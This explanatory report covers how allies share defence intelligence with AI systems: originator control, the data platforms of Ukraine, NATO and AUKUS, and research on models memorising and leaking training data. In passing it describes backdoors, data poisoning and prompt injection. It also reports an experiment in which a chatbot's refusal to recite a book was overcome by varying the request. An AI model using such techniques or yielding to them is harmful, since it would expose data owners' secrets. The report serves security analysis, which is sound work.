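# Security of defence data that allies share through AI systems

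## What defence data do allies share, and who might misuse it?

Allied governments share intelligence reports, sensor recordings, images and military software so that each has more information than its own agencies collect. They protect this material with classification levels, vetted staff, separate networks and a rule called originator control, under which whoever supplied a piece of information decides who else may receive it. Over the past decade, armed forces and intelligence services have begun to feed such material into machine-learning systems, programs that derive their behaviour from examples. Security then depends partly on what those systems retain and disclose, and on who can tamper with the data they are given.

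### Reports, recordings and the agreements behind them

The most familiar kind of data that allies share is finished intelligence, a written assessment ready for a minister or a commander. *Machine Learning for Intelligence* (Voutaz, 2025), a study for the Swiss defence procurement office, describes the process that produces it as a loop. A decision-maker states what he needs to know, staff collect and process data, analysts judge what the data mean and write the assessment, and the reader's response starts the next round.

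Raw sensor data, such as uninterpreted satellite images, radar returns, sonar recordings and intercepted radio traffic, come from the early part of that loop. They reveal more than a report does, because an expert can work out from them how sharp the camera is or where the listening post stands. Allies also share targeting data, which give the position and identity of something a force may strike and are often useful only for minutes. They share logistics data, such as fuel and ammunition stocks, and software. The software includes the libraries that aircraft use to recognise hostile radars, and it increasingly includes trained models.

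The volume of shared data is one reason to use machine learning. Byman (2025), in *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing With Allies and Partners*, cites Stephen Lander, a former head of Britain's Security Service, who said that some countries store haystacks and others keep only needles, and that a country used to keeping needles may be overwhelmed when it receives a haystack. Software can search these large collections, and Voutaz gives the example of using the coordinates of an object found on a satellite image to retrieve phone photographs, social media posts and radio signals from the same place and time.

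The closest standing arrangement is the Five Eyes, made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. NATO, with 32 members, circulates information under its own markings. But most sharing is between two governments at a time. Byman found that services prefer this mainly for security, since every extra recipient adds a chance of a leak or a spy.

These relationships also change. US allies are reassessing their dependence on American intelligence and moving toward autonomy, according to the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026). An official from a Five Eyes country, quoted in Newsday's *In secret memo, Hegseth restricts U.S.-Canada defense relationship* (2026), said that US officials had shared less over the past year without announcing a change. The Pentagon's spokesman said that its new restrictions on dealings with Canada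 would not affect defence intelligence sharing.

### How one report reaches a second ally

Classification levels rank information by the harm its disclosure would do. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set three for the United States: Confidential for expected damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The order still defines the American rules, as the Information Security Oversight Office confirmed in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Other systems do not match these levels exactly. NATO, for example, has a fourth level, Restricted, below Confidential.

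To read a classified item, a person needs both a clearance for its level and a need-to-know, meaning a task that requires that particular information. Release markings also restrict access by nationality. The main American ones appear in *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (2013), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. NOFORN bars foreign nationals. REL TO precedes a list of countries that may receive the item, and RELIDO leaves the decision to a designated disclosure officer. DISPLAY ONLY lets an official show the item to a foreign partner without handing over a copy. A separate marking, ORCON, indicates originator control.

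To see how these rules work together, suppose that Norway's intelligence service learns from a shipyard worker that a Russian submarine will sail with a new sonar. The service writes a report, classifies it as secret and gives it to the United States on condition that nobody passes it on without Norway's consent.

The American agency that receives the report may keep the Norwegian marking or assign an American classification level that gives the report at least as much protection. It also adds ORCON, which ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* allows when a foreign government has made that marking a condition of sharing the information. ORCON limits who may read the report, and recipients also need the originator's permission before taking investigative, operational or legal action on it.

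An American analyst now writes an assessment of Russian submarines, drawing two paragraphs from the Norwegian report and a third from American satellite images. Under Obama's order, the analyst must list these sources and carry their markings into the new document. Each paragraph starts with its own marking, which is ORCON for the two Norwegian paragraphs and might be NOFORN for the satellite paragraph.

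US officials then decide that Japan should see the warning, so they have to ask Norway for permission. For requests between American agencies, ODNI's guidance on originator control requires a justification and a list of every proposed use and recipient. The originating agency has three days to answer, generally extendable to seven, and 24 hours in urgent cases. Those deadlines do not bind Norway. It might refuse, or it might agree to a version without the detail that points to the shipyard. If it agrees, an official adds Japan to the release marking on the two paragraphs, removes the satellite paragraph and sends the rest. Japan may not pass the warning to a fourth country without another request for permission.

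Britain applies the same principle to the information it receives. According to the UK government's *Protecting international RESTRICTED classified information* (2020), only the originator can decide whether a marking remains valid, and only a government or an international organisation can be an originator. A contractor who writes a restricted document therefore cannot make that decision.

The system is slow and biased toward secrecy. One US official told Byman of "wild overclassification", which Byman links to much harsher penalties for sharing too much than for sharing too little. But Norway can still track its two paragraphs, because they remain intact and labelled at every step.

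### What training does to a document

A machine-learning model is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. A small image classifier may have a few million of them and a large language model hundreds of billions. The weights start out more or less random. In training, a program feeds the model an example (a photograph of a ship, or the opening of a sentence), compares the output with the right answer (the ship's class, or the next word) and computes how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

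new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

The slope is usually an average over a batch of dozens or thousands of examples, and the program repeats the step many thousands of times.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. A defence ministry that cannot afford to build a large model can fine-tune a commercial one on its own archive. Voutaz expects much of the value for intelligence services to come from such private data and adapted models. In a query, a user gives the finished model an input and receives an output, without changing the model's weights.

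If a model is trained on the Norwegian report and 200,000 other documents, the report's words help determine the slope in a few of the batches, and each of those steps changes nearly all the weights. The final weights are the starting values plus the sum of all the steps, so nobody can tell which part of a weight came from Norway, just as nobody can recover individual deposits from a bank balance. The weights therefore contain no separate paragraph that could be marked ORCON.

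The central difficulty with using shared data for machine learning is deciding whether a trained model must carry the data's control markings. ODNI's markings directive requires that these markings be "carried forward to any new format or medium which incorporates the information". Whether a model's weights incorporate a report depends on whether someone can extract the report, or something useful about it, from them. That has to be tested by experiment, because a classification officer cannot determine it by reading the file. The same directive also requires staff to avoid, as far as possible, mixing controlled and uncontrolled information within one portion of a document, but training mixes all the data together in the weights.

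Training a model on shared intelligence weakens the originator's control in two ways. Washington can withhold the satellite paragraph of a report from Japan and send the other two, but it cannot separate out the weights that came from American data before sharing a model, so officials have to choose one marking for the whole model. If Norway withdraws its consent, Washington can delete a report, but the sure way to remove the report's influence from a model is to retrain the model without it.

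Obama's order contains one provision written for a similar problem. It lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association that none reveals alone. For example, a year of fuel delivery records can show where a brigade is going. A model trained on those records may have learned the pattern without storing any of them.

Some AI systems leave the documents intact. A retrieval system, for example, looks up stored documents and answers from them. The files keep their markings, so security depends on whether the software enforces those markings for each user.

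### Attacks on confidentiality and attacks on integrity

Security specialists classify attacks by the attacker's goal. The standard scheme for machine learning is the taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It distinguishes attacks on confidentiality (which the field usually calls privacy), integrity and availability.

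Attacks on confidentiality can reveal information about a model's training data. Training-data extraction gets a model to output passages or images from its training set. Model inversion, which the taxonomy classes as data reconstruction, uses a model's outputs or weights to rebuild typical or actual training inputs. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data, so Moscow could use it to learn that the Americans hold a certain intercept. Property inference reveals a general fact about the whole training set, such as the share of its images from one region.

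An attacker who targets integrity wants the model to make errors that benefit him. He can poison the training data by adding false or crafted records. Poisoning can install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the model passes its tests but fails when the trigger appears in use. Evasion changes the model's input rather than the model itself, for instance with a pattern painted on a vehicle. Availability attacks slow a system down or make it unusable.

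The division is less clear for systems that generate text. Vassilev and colleagues list backdoors and prompt injection under both integrity and privacy. Prompt injection is text hidden in a document or message that an AI system follows as if it were an instruction. A planted document might lead an assistant to misreport a convoy's position or disclose a file.

They found that partners can encrypt their data throughout training and still lose some of it later, because someone who queries the finished model may be able to extract information. They also found that the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that most defences are in place because they have worked so far.

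What an attacker can do also depends on what he knows. In a white-box attack, he knows the whole system, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, he can do little more than send queries. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, and they are often assumed to involve an attacker who holds data resembling the training set, as an ally would if it photographed the same ships from a neighbouring fjord.

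### Five adversaries and what each can reach

The possible attackers differ mainly in the access they start with, and the table lists what each would normally have. In federated learning, partners train a model together while each keeps its data on its own systems. "Training updates" are the changes to the model's weights that they send one another.

| Adversary | Queries | Weights | Training updates | Stored files |
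|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state outside | Seldom | By theft or capture | No | No |
| Insider | Yes | If an engineer or administrator | If on the training team | Those the account opens |
| Curious ally | Yes, on a shared system | If partners distribute copies | In federated learning | Those released to it |
| Supplier | While it hosts or maintains the system | Usually | If it runs the training | If it hosts the archive |
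| Intruder in the weakest partner's network | As that partner | As that partner | As that partner | Whatever the breached machines hold |

The hostile state is the weakest threat to confidentiality as long as the model stays on a closed network, though it may capture a model aboard a drone along with the drone. It can threaten integrity more easily, because it owns many of the ships, radars and websites that allied systems observe and can shape some of their data without breaking into anything. Break-ins may also be getting easier. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported a Five Eyes warning that the most advanced AI could accelerate both cyberattacks and defence against them.

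An insider already has a clearance and an account, and a model can give them access to more data. An analyst with a need-to-know for one region may be able to query a system trained on data from ten. An administrator can also copy the model's weights. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

The curious ally uses the access that its partners gave it, and its queries look like ordinary work. It may want to know how well a partner's sensors perform, or what that partner has collected about it. Byman quotes Henry Kissinger's remark that there are no friendly intelligence agencies, "only the intelligence agencies of friendly powers". Exposing such spying does damage, as Edward Snowden's disclosures did in 2013.

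A supplier may have written the training code, chosen the original model and kept a maintenance connection. Vassilev and colleagues treat control of source code as a separate capability, which in some cases is enough to install a backdoor. Users who rely on a supplier can also lose service without any attack. Parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, after the White House imposed limits in June 2026.

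The intruder in the weakest partner's network is usually the hostile state again, this time using an ally's credentials. Byman notes that China and Russia have excellent intelligence services and that America and its partners are vulnerable to them. The risk grows with the number of partners. Suppose that each partner independently runs a 5 per cent risk of a serious breach in a given year. The chance that at least one of n partners suffers a breach is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 10 per cent for two partners, 23 per cent for five and 81 per cent for 32. The 5 per cent is invented and real breaches are not independent, but the risk still rises as partners are added, whether they share documents or models. A thief who breaches one partner's archive gets what others chose to send there. If all the partners hold copies of a jointly trained model, however, he gets whatever he can extract from its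 weights, which may include secrets from states that never sent the breached partner a file.

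## Where do allies already pool defence data for AI?

The best-documented pool of defence data for allied AI is in Ukraine. In March 2026 the Ukrainian government opened its recordings of the war with Russia to partners who want to train models on them. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes this as a world first in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. Britain, Germany and Denmark have since signed agreements with Kyiv. NATO has built a cloud for classified Ukrainian data. Australia, Britain and the United States share algorithms for finding submarines.

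Allies want the Ukrainian data partly because they record so little of their own. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) report in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* that American warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, of which the US Navy captures only a tiny percentage. They add that American and Israeli combat data come largely from overhead surveillance and operations against weaker opponents, which makes the data a poor substitute for data from a conventional war with heavy drone use.

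Allies that pool defence data for AI can share the raw data, the training updates, the finished model weights, or only the answers that the system returns to its users. The risk to the data's owner depends on which of these they share.

### From a drone's camera to a training set

Suppose a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone films a Russian air-defence launcher at the edge of a wood. The video goes into DELTA, the battle-management system that Ukrainian forces use to follow events at the front. Staff select frames from the video, mark the launcher in each and label it. The frames then become part of the dataset of Avengers AI Labs, a platform that Ukraine's defence ministry runs for training models.

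That dataset contains 5 million annotated frames, most of them from DELTA, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The frames show tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones, and the ministry keeps adding more. One centre within the ministry developed both DELTA and Avengers Labs and manages the data, so the frame of the launcher has stayed with one owner up to this point.

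The 5 million frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights. If there were 50,000 flights, each would have supplied an average of 100 frames, many showing the same vehicle moments apart. The dataset therefore covers far fewer than 5 million separate scenes.

The ministry has already used the frames to train a target detector that runs inside DELTA. The detector processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, and the ministry says it finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. The ministry's announcement gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how far an operator should trust an alert.

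### What stays inside the platform and what leaves

A government resolution of 12 March 2026 sets the rules for outside users, which the Ukrainian law firm Asters summarises in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*. A company may train, configure and test its models with the ministry's software, but it may not have direct access that would let it extract, copy or transfer the ministry's content. On a platform of this kind, a company typically supplies its model and training code, the platform runs the code on the protected frames, and the company receives test scores and eventually the trained weights.

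The ministry also anonymises the data and delays their release to avoid endangering people who are still fighting, as Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. In its public descriptions, the ministry does not say how long the delay is or which details it removes. Even with the unit's name deleted, a picture of a recognisable village shows where the drone flew. A longer delay protects the crews better but makes the frames less useful, since drone technology changes every six weeks on average, by the UK government's estimate.

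Applicants must pass an ownership check. The ministry excludes companies whose owners or managers have links to Russia, companies that own businesses there, and companies under international or Ukrainian sanctions. Those that pass sign an agreement that sets terms for the territory and period of use, confidentiality, subcontractors, and how the ministry will monitor compliance. Ukrainian companies pay nothing. Foreign defence authorities can also gain access through a treaty or a separate agreement.

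Most of these protections apply to the data, but companies train models to use them outside the platform. The British defence ministry has asked companies for technology that keeps working when communications are degraded or satellite navigation is unavailable. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot send pictures to a server for analysis, so it has to carry the model's weights on board. The weights also have to be on board for a common use that the Ukrainian ministry describes, in which an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself through the last part of its flight. These drones fly over enemy territory, where Russian troops may recover the weights from a wreck.

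The resolution counts AI models among the military goods that the project produces, and Asters notes that exporting such goods requires a permit from Ukraine's state export control service. An official could therefore examine a model before it goes abroad, but neither Asters nor the ministry describes a test for whether someone could recover the training frames from the weights.

Steckler and Winter-Levy interpret the ban on taking the videos away as a bargaining tool. They argue that a country loses its leverage when it hands over its data, whereas partners who need new footage have to keep dealing with Kyiv. The ministry can also change or withdraw partners' permissions, because one centre controls all access.

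That is a good argument about bargaining power but a weaker one about secrecy. When the ministry withdraws permission, the partner can no longer train on new frames, but it keeps any model it has already taken home. The model will become less useful as drones and tactics change, but some of what it might reveal, such as how Ukrainian crews film and choose their targets, could stay sensitive for longer.

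### Britain, Germany and Denmark

President Zelenskyy and Prime Minister Burnham signed the British agreement in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. It makes Britain the first foreign country with access to Avengers Labs, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, as Livingstone notes, but had not let a foreign country use the platform. The new agreement allows Britain to train models where the data are kept, while one from June 2025 provided for Ukrainian data from the front to go to British drone manufacturers.

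The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* sets out the political terms. Britain and Ukraine plan to develop models together, build secure routes for data and computing, and jointly check that the resulting systems work as intended. They promise to respect each other's sovereignty over data. They will also extend the results to trusted allies "by mutual agreement", which resembles originator control for models. Britain would need Ukraine's consent, for example, to give Poland a jointly developed target detector. But the declaration creates no legal obligations, so any enforceable limit has to come from the access agreements or from export law.

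Three British companies, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, are involved in the first pilot projects. One project uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that guards military bases. The government said in August that a trial at a British defence site was about to begin. It did not say which Ukrainian data the project uses. The data may well come from a source other than Avengers Labs, which holds mainly pictures, because a buried cable senses vibration. The second project explores low-power chips that could run AI on drones and robots.

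Britain may later put the data to more sensitive uses. A defence source said that it was considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions", according to Rozouvan (2026) in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*. In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects. The companies will train their models without the data leaving the protected system, as Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*.

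If one of these companies trained a model on the frame of the Russian launcher, the frame would stay in the Ukrainian system, but the model's weights, which it had slightly changed, would go to Britain and perhaps from there to a third country.

Ukraine's agreement with Germany came earlier, in April 2026, and may be broader. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that partners would gain access to battlefield data "from DELTA and other digital systems" (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). His wording leaves open whether German partners receive copies or have to work inside a Ukrainian platform.

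The German agreement also covers the exchange of defence data and joint projects to analyse how weapons perform, the Odessa Journal reported. If those projects include German equipment, Ukraine would hold data that Germany also has reason to protect, because a year of records from a howitzer or an air-defence battery would show an enemy when it fails.

Denmark joined Ukraine's Avengers Labs in November 2026. The two countries signed a letter of intent on AI and data for defence, as Singsit (2026) reported in *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*. The Danish armed forces' new AI centre signed the access agreement with Ukraine's defence ministry, according to Teige (2026) in *Danish Military Joins Ukraine's AI Lab*. The centre will therefore have direct access to the platform, whereas Britain has so far emphasised access for companies.

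Foreign companies can also test their products in combat in Ukraine and get feedback from the troops. The American company Shield AI is working to integrate its Hivemind autonomy software into Ukrainian drones.

### The Dataroom and its American builder

Ukraine keeps a second collection of training data, the Dataroom, under tighter limits. It opened in January 2026 and contains visual and thermal images of aerial targets, especially the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Developers use the images to train interceptor drones to detect and pursue such targets. The images cover different weather, times of day and sensors, so a model trained on them also works at night or in cloud.

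Only Ukrainian companies could use the Dataroom at its launch, mainly because the information is so sensitive, according to Gosselin-Malo's *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (2026). By June, more than 100 of them had access, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

Yet a foreign company helped build it. The ministry lists the creators as two Ukrainian ministries, the armed forces, a military intelligence research institute and Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments. Ukraine already uses another Palantir product to combine data on enemy positions from commercial satellites, drones and other sensors.

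The ministry's announcement omits where the Dataroom servers are and whether Palantir's engineers can log in to maintain them, so it is unclear whether any images leave Ukraine. An engineer with that access might see data that Ukraine does not show to allied governments.

### NATO's cloud and the Maven Smart System

Ukraine does not let companies download the Avengers dataset, but it wants to give other data to a joint NATO-Ukrainian centre in Poland that analyses the war and trains forces in its lessons. In late 2025, Tom Goffus, NATO's assistant secretary general for operations, said the alliance was preparing a cloud that could handle large amounts of Ukrainian battlefield data and hoped to have it working in January 2026, according to Defense One's *NATO has built a cloud for Ukraine’s classified battle data*. Google is supplying the cloud, according to RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and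 analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025).

The equipment was ready, but Goffus said that "we don't yet have a policy on how to accredit it". A classified system needs accreditation, a security authority's formal decision that it may handle information at a given level. Goffus explained that NATO had designed its security tools for networks and wanted to move to security designed for the cloud.

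A traditional secret network is protected mostly at its boundary, because everyone inside has a clearance and the network has no open connection to the outside. In a shared cloud, data with different owners and markings may sit on the same machines, and software controls who can open what. An accreditor has to judge whether that software, which may change from month to month, gives every user the right access.

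Goffus planned to learn from American cloud companies that already run secret systems for the US government. He wanted NATO to build the system from scratch with commercial products, but to own it and control access to it. Governments may find it hard to agree on what ownership requires. An analyst at RUSI, a British defence institute, observed that NATO members disagree about what makes a cloud "sovereign", and that this delays purchases and makes systems harder to connect.

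In the longer term, Goffus would like member states to buy the sensors and NATO to combine the data in a common layer "that everybody can pull from". That would save 32 governments from building separate connections to one another. It would also put raw data from many owners in one place, where an intruder with one member's credentials could read whatever that member could access in the cloud.

In March 2025 NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters in Belgium that runs the alliance's military operations. The software combines material such as satellite images, intelligence reports and the positions of forces, and helps staff find targets and plan operations.

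A system like this can disclose secrets in its answers even when the underlying files stay closed. If a Spanish officer asks for air-defence sites along a river, the answer may draw on a Norwegian intercept and an American satellite image. He learns what both sources found, whether or not he was cleared to see either one.

Poland has signed its own contract for Maven, as Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*. Palantir therefore supplies the Polish armed forces, NATO's operational headquarters and Ukraine's Dataroom. Europeans disagree about this dependence on American companies. Separate installations do not have to exchange data, but an attacker who tampered with Palantir's software before delivery might reach several of them.

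### Algorithms that cross borders

Australia, Britain and the United States share AI models under AUKUS, their pact on submarines and other military technology. In a British trial in April 2023, they exchanged models and retrained some of them while the drones carrying them were in flight. In December 2023, their defence ministers announced common AI algorithms for the P-8A, a patrol aircraft that all three countries fly, to process data from each country's sonobuoys. Sonobuoys are floating devices that aircraft drop into the sea to pick up sounds and radio them back.

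If the algorithms run on each country's aircraft, each country needs a copy of the weights, so the weights cross borders even if the training recordings don't. Those recordings may be more sensitive than most Ukrainian drone footage. A picture of a Russian tank mainly reveals something about Russia, but a recording of a Russian submarine also reveals that the listener once got close enough to make it, and navies guard that information even from allies.

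Outside AUKUS, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory also showed that they could jointly develop, train and deploy algorithms for both countries' forces, as Ripple described in *US, UK research labs collaborate on autonomy, artificial intelligence*. The United States plans to train models on classified data, which would make any model weights it shares more sensitive.

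The table shows what crosses a border in each arrangement. It has no entry for training updates, because none of the announcements above mentions partners exchanging them. "Probably" marks an inference from how the partners intend to use the models.

| Arrangement | Who collects and stores the data | Who trains or uses the system | What crosses a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avengers Labs, Ukrainian companies | Ukrainian forces collect; defence ministry stores | Ministry and licensed companies | Weights, if a company exports its model |
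| Avengers Labs, British access | Same | British companies, for British and Ukrainian use | Weights, probably |
| Avengers Labs, Danish access | Same | Danish military AI centre | Weights, probably |
| German agreement | Ukrainian forces collect; storage terms not announced | German partners | Raw data or weights |
| Dataroom | Ukrainian forces collect; server location not announced | Over 100 Ukrainian companies | Raw data, if Palantir has access from abroad |
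| NATO cloud in Poland | Ukrainian forces collect; NATO stores | Staff of the joint centre | Raw data |
| Maven Smart System NATO | Member states and NATO | Allied Command Operations | Answers, and the data that members contribute |
| AUKUS submarine detection | Each country's patrol aircraft | All three countries | Weights, and possibly recordings |

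## Can a model reveal the secret data it was trained on?

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Commercial models were already answering questions in classified settings, including questions about targets in Iran, but this use did not change the models' weights. If models were trained on classified data, intelligence such as surveillance reports "could become embedded into the models themselves", according to the passage quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. How much of that intelligence an attacker could extract depends on what the model memorises and what access the attacker has.

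### The American plan

The companies would train copies of their models in a data centre accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely, and only with suitable clearance. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the department planned to test how well the models performed with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, before using any classified data. Earlier contracts covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

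These safeguards protect the data from the company and from outsiders during training, but they do little to limit what users can learn from the finished model. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised this objection. He did not expect the secrets to become public, because the models would be for military use only. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* summarised his concern that staff could get information above their clearance if the whole department used one model.

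*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) reports an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst. An analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from secret agents on Chinese military technology, but could ask a model trained on everything for the agents' real names. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Raymond said. He has a commercial interest in this objection because his company prepares documents for retrieval systems, the main alternative to training on secrets. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, does not sell such a product and described the same dilemma, in which a model given too little data cannot do its job and one given enough "knows too much".

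The published accounts of the plan do not mention allied data. But American archives contain foreign reports, and a model trained on such an archive might reveal the Norwegian submarine report to an American whom Norway never approved to read it.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run their models on its classified networks. The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, covers deployment and does not mention training on classified data. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers after a contract dispute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that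 the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT does not train on the sensitive but unclassified data it handles.

Palantir already offers US agencies a system for training NVIDIA's open models on their own data, on machines cut off from other networks. Agencies keep the resulting weights, which NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes as encoding "their operational knowledge". NVIDIA presents this as a benefit, but weights that encode such knowledge could also reveal it. None of these announcements shows that a company has begun training on classified data.

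### Why models memorise

Training rewards a model for predicting its examples correctly. General patterns are enough to predict most text. For example, a model trained on many naval reports can predict that a submarine "left port" without storing any one report. But general patterns are not enough to predict the name of a shipyard worker who acted as an informant. The model can reduce its error on that name only by storing it, or at least by storing enough information to make it more probable than other names.

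A model is much more likely to store a passage that is repeated in its training data, because every copy pushes the weights in roughly the same direction. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks*, found that language models generated a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Intelligence archives contain a lot of repetition because a good report reappears in summaries, briefings and follow-up assessments, often in the same words. Software can delete exact copies before training, but it will miss many paraphrases that repeat the same name.

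Rare records are also at risk. Feldman (2020) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when a dataset contains many unusual kinds of example, each represented only once or a few times, a learner must memorise some of these examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. Suppose a navy has one photograph of a new Russian frigate and wants a model to recognise the ship. A model that does so has probably stored something specific to that photograph.

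A model can store only a limited amount of data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by storing them. As they added more strings, storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. They then trained models on ordinary text and found that memorisation grew until the models reached this limit. After that, the models stored less about individual passages and relied more on general patterns.

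This gives a rough comparison between public and military models. Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the capacity available for each one is

bits per token = 3.6 × number of weights ÷ number of training tokens

Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves 0.002 bits of storage capacity per token. Such a model can store almost none of the specific details in its training data. If a ministry fine-tunes a model of this size on the 200,000 documents from the Norwegian example, with 1,000 tokens each, the same calculation gives 144 bits per token. A token of ordinary English carries only a few bits of information for a model that already predicts English well, so the model has room for the whole archive.

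The model may not store the whole archive, even though it has room. Earlier training on public text has already used much of its capacity, and a short round of fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. The figure for 8 billion weights is also an extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues tested models of at most 1.5 billion. Even so, limited capacity gives little protection to a small secret archive, though it protects most of the public text used to train a large commercial model.

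### Training-data extraction

To extract memorised text, an attacker gives the model an opening, which may be a few words or a page, and lets it continue. He repeats this many times because the model picks each token partly at random. He then looks for passages to which the model assigns a suspiciously high probability, especially one much higher than a similar model trained on other data assigns. Finally, he has to check whether the passages are genuine.

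Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a model can reveal text it was trained on. They generated 600,000 passages with OpenAI's GPT-2, ranked them and examined 1,800 of those that seemed most likely to contain copied text. Of these, 604 contained text from the training data, including people's names and contact details. The researchers confirmed the matches with OpenAI's help, which a foreign spy would not have.

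The amount an attacker can extract depends heavily on how much of the document they already have. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues tested a model with 6 billion weights on passages from its training data, using a sample that deliberately overrepresented repeated passages. The model completed 33 per cent of the passages word for word after an opening of 50 tokens and 65 per cent after 450. Allies often hold most of a document already. If Japan received the Norwegian report without the detail about the shipyard, a Japanese analyst might recover it by entering the surrounding sentences into a model trained on the full version.

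More recent experiments have recovered whole books. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that each model would produce the next 50 exactly. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, that probability was at least one half for passages making up 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. The models had memorised little of most other books.

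Commercial chatbots have filters and training that should stop them from reciting such text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them. They first checked whether each chatbot would continue a short opening from a book, then repeatedly asked it to go on. They counted only long stretches that matched the original almost word for word. They recovered 77 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70 per cent from Grok 3 without having to get round any refusal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused until they varied the request, then produced 96 per cent. GPT-4.1 needed far more attempts and stopped after 4 per cent.

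Newer models have replaced all four, but the experiment shows that a model can still contain memorised text that it refuses to recite. A ministry should therefore not treat a chatbot's refusal to recite a report as evidence that the report is absent from its weights.

The experiment is weaker evidence about secrets that appear rarely in the training data. The web contains many copies and quotations of a famous novel, while an agent's name may appear in only three documents. The researchers also had the book, so they could give the model its opening and check every line of the output.

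For a rare secret, the number of attempts becomes important. If the model produces the passage with probability q each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt to extract a secret has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts give about 63 per cent. Limiting queries therefore helps, but an insider can spread 1,000 questions over a year of normal work.

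### Model inversion

Extraction works on models that generate text or images. A target detector returns only a label and a score, such as "launcher, 94 per cent", so an attacker has to infer the training data from those outputs.

He chooses a label and starts with a blank or random picture. He then calculates how the score for that label would change if each pixel were slightly brighter, and adjusts the pixels to raise it:

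new pixel = old pixel + step size × slope of the score

This method uses the same calculation as training but changes the picture instead of the model's weights. After many steps, the picture shows what the model associates most strongly with the label.

In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) reconstructed faces from a face-recognition model that recognised 40 people. Starting with only a person's name and access to the model, they produced a blurry portrait of that person. They then asked online workers to pick the person out of a line-up, and the most skilled workers chose correctly up to 95 per cent of the time. In their tests, rounding the model's scores blocked the attack, because small changes to a pixel no longer changed the rounded score.

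The attack worked so well partly because every picture with the same label showed the same face. Most military labels cover many different objects. Ukraine's frames of tanks show thousands of vehicles from many angles, so inversion would probably produce a blurred image of an average tank, which would reveal nothing secret. The danger is greater when a label refers to one object. If an AUKUS navy trained a model to recognise individual submarines by their sound, inversion might recover the typical sound of one submarine and show the country that owns it which noises give it away.

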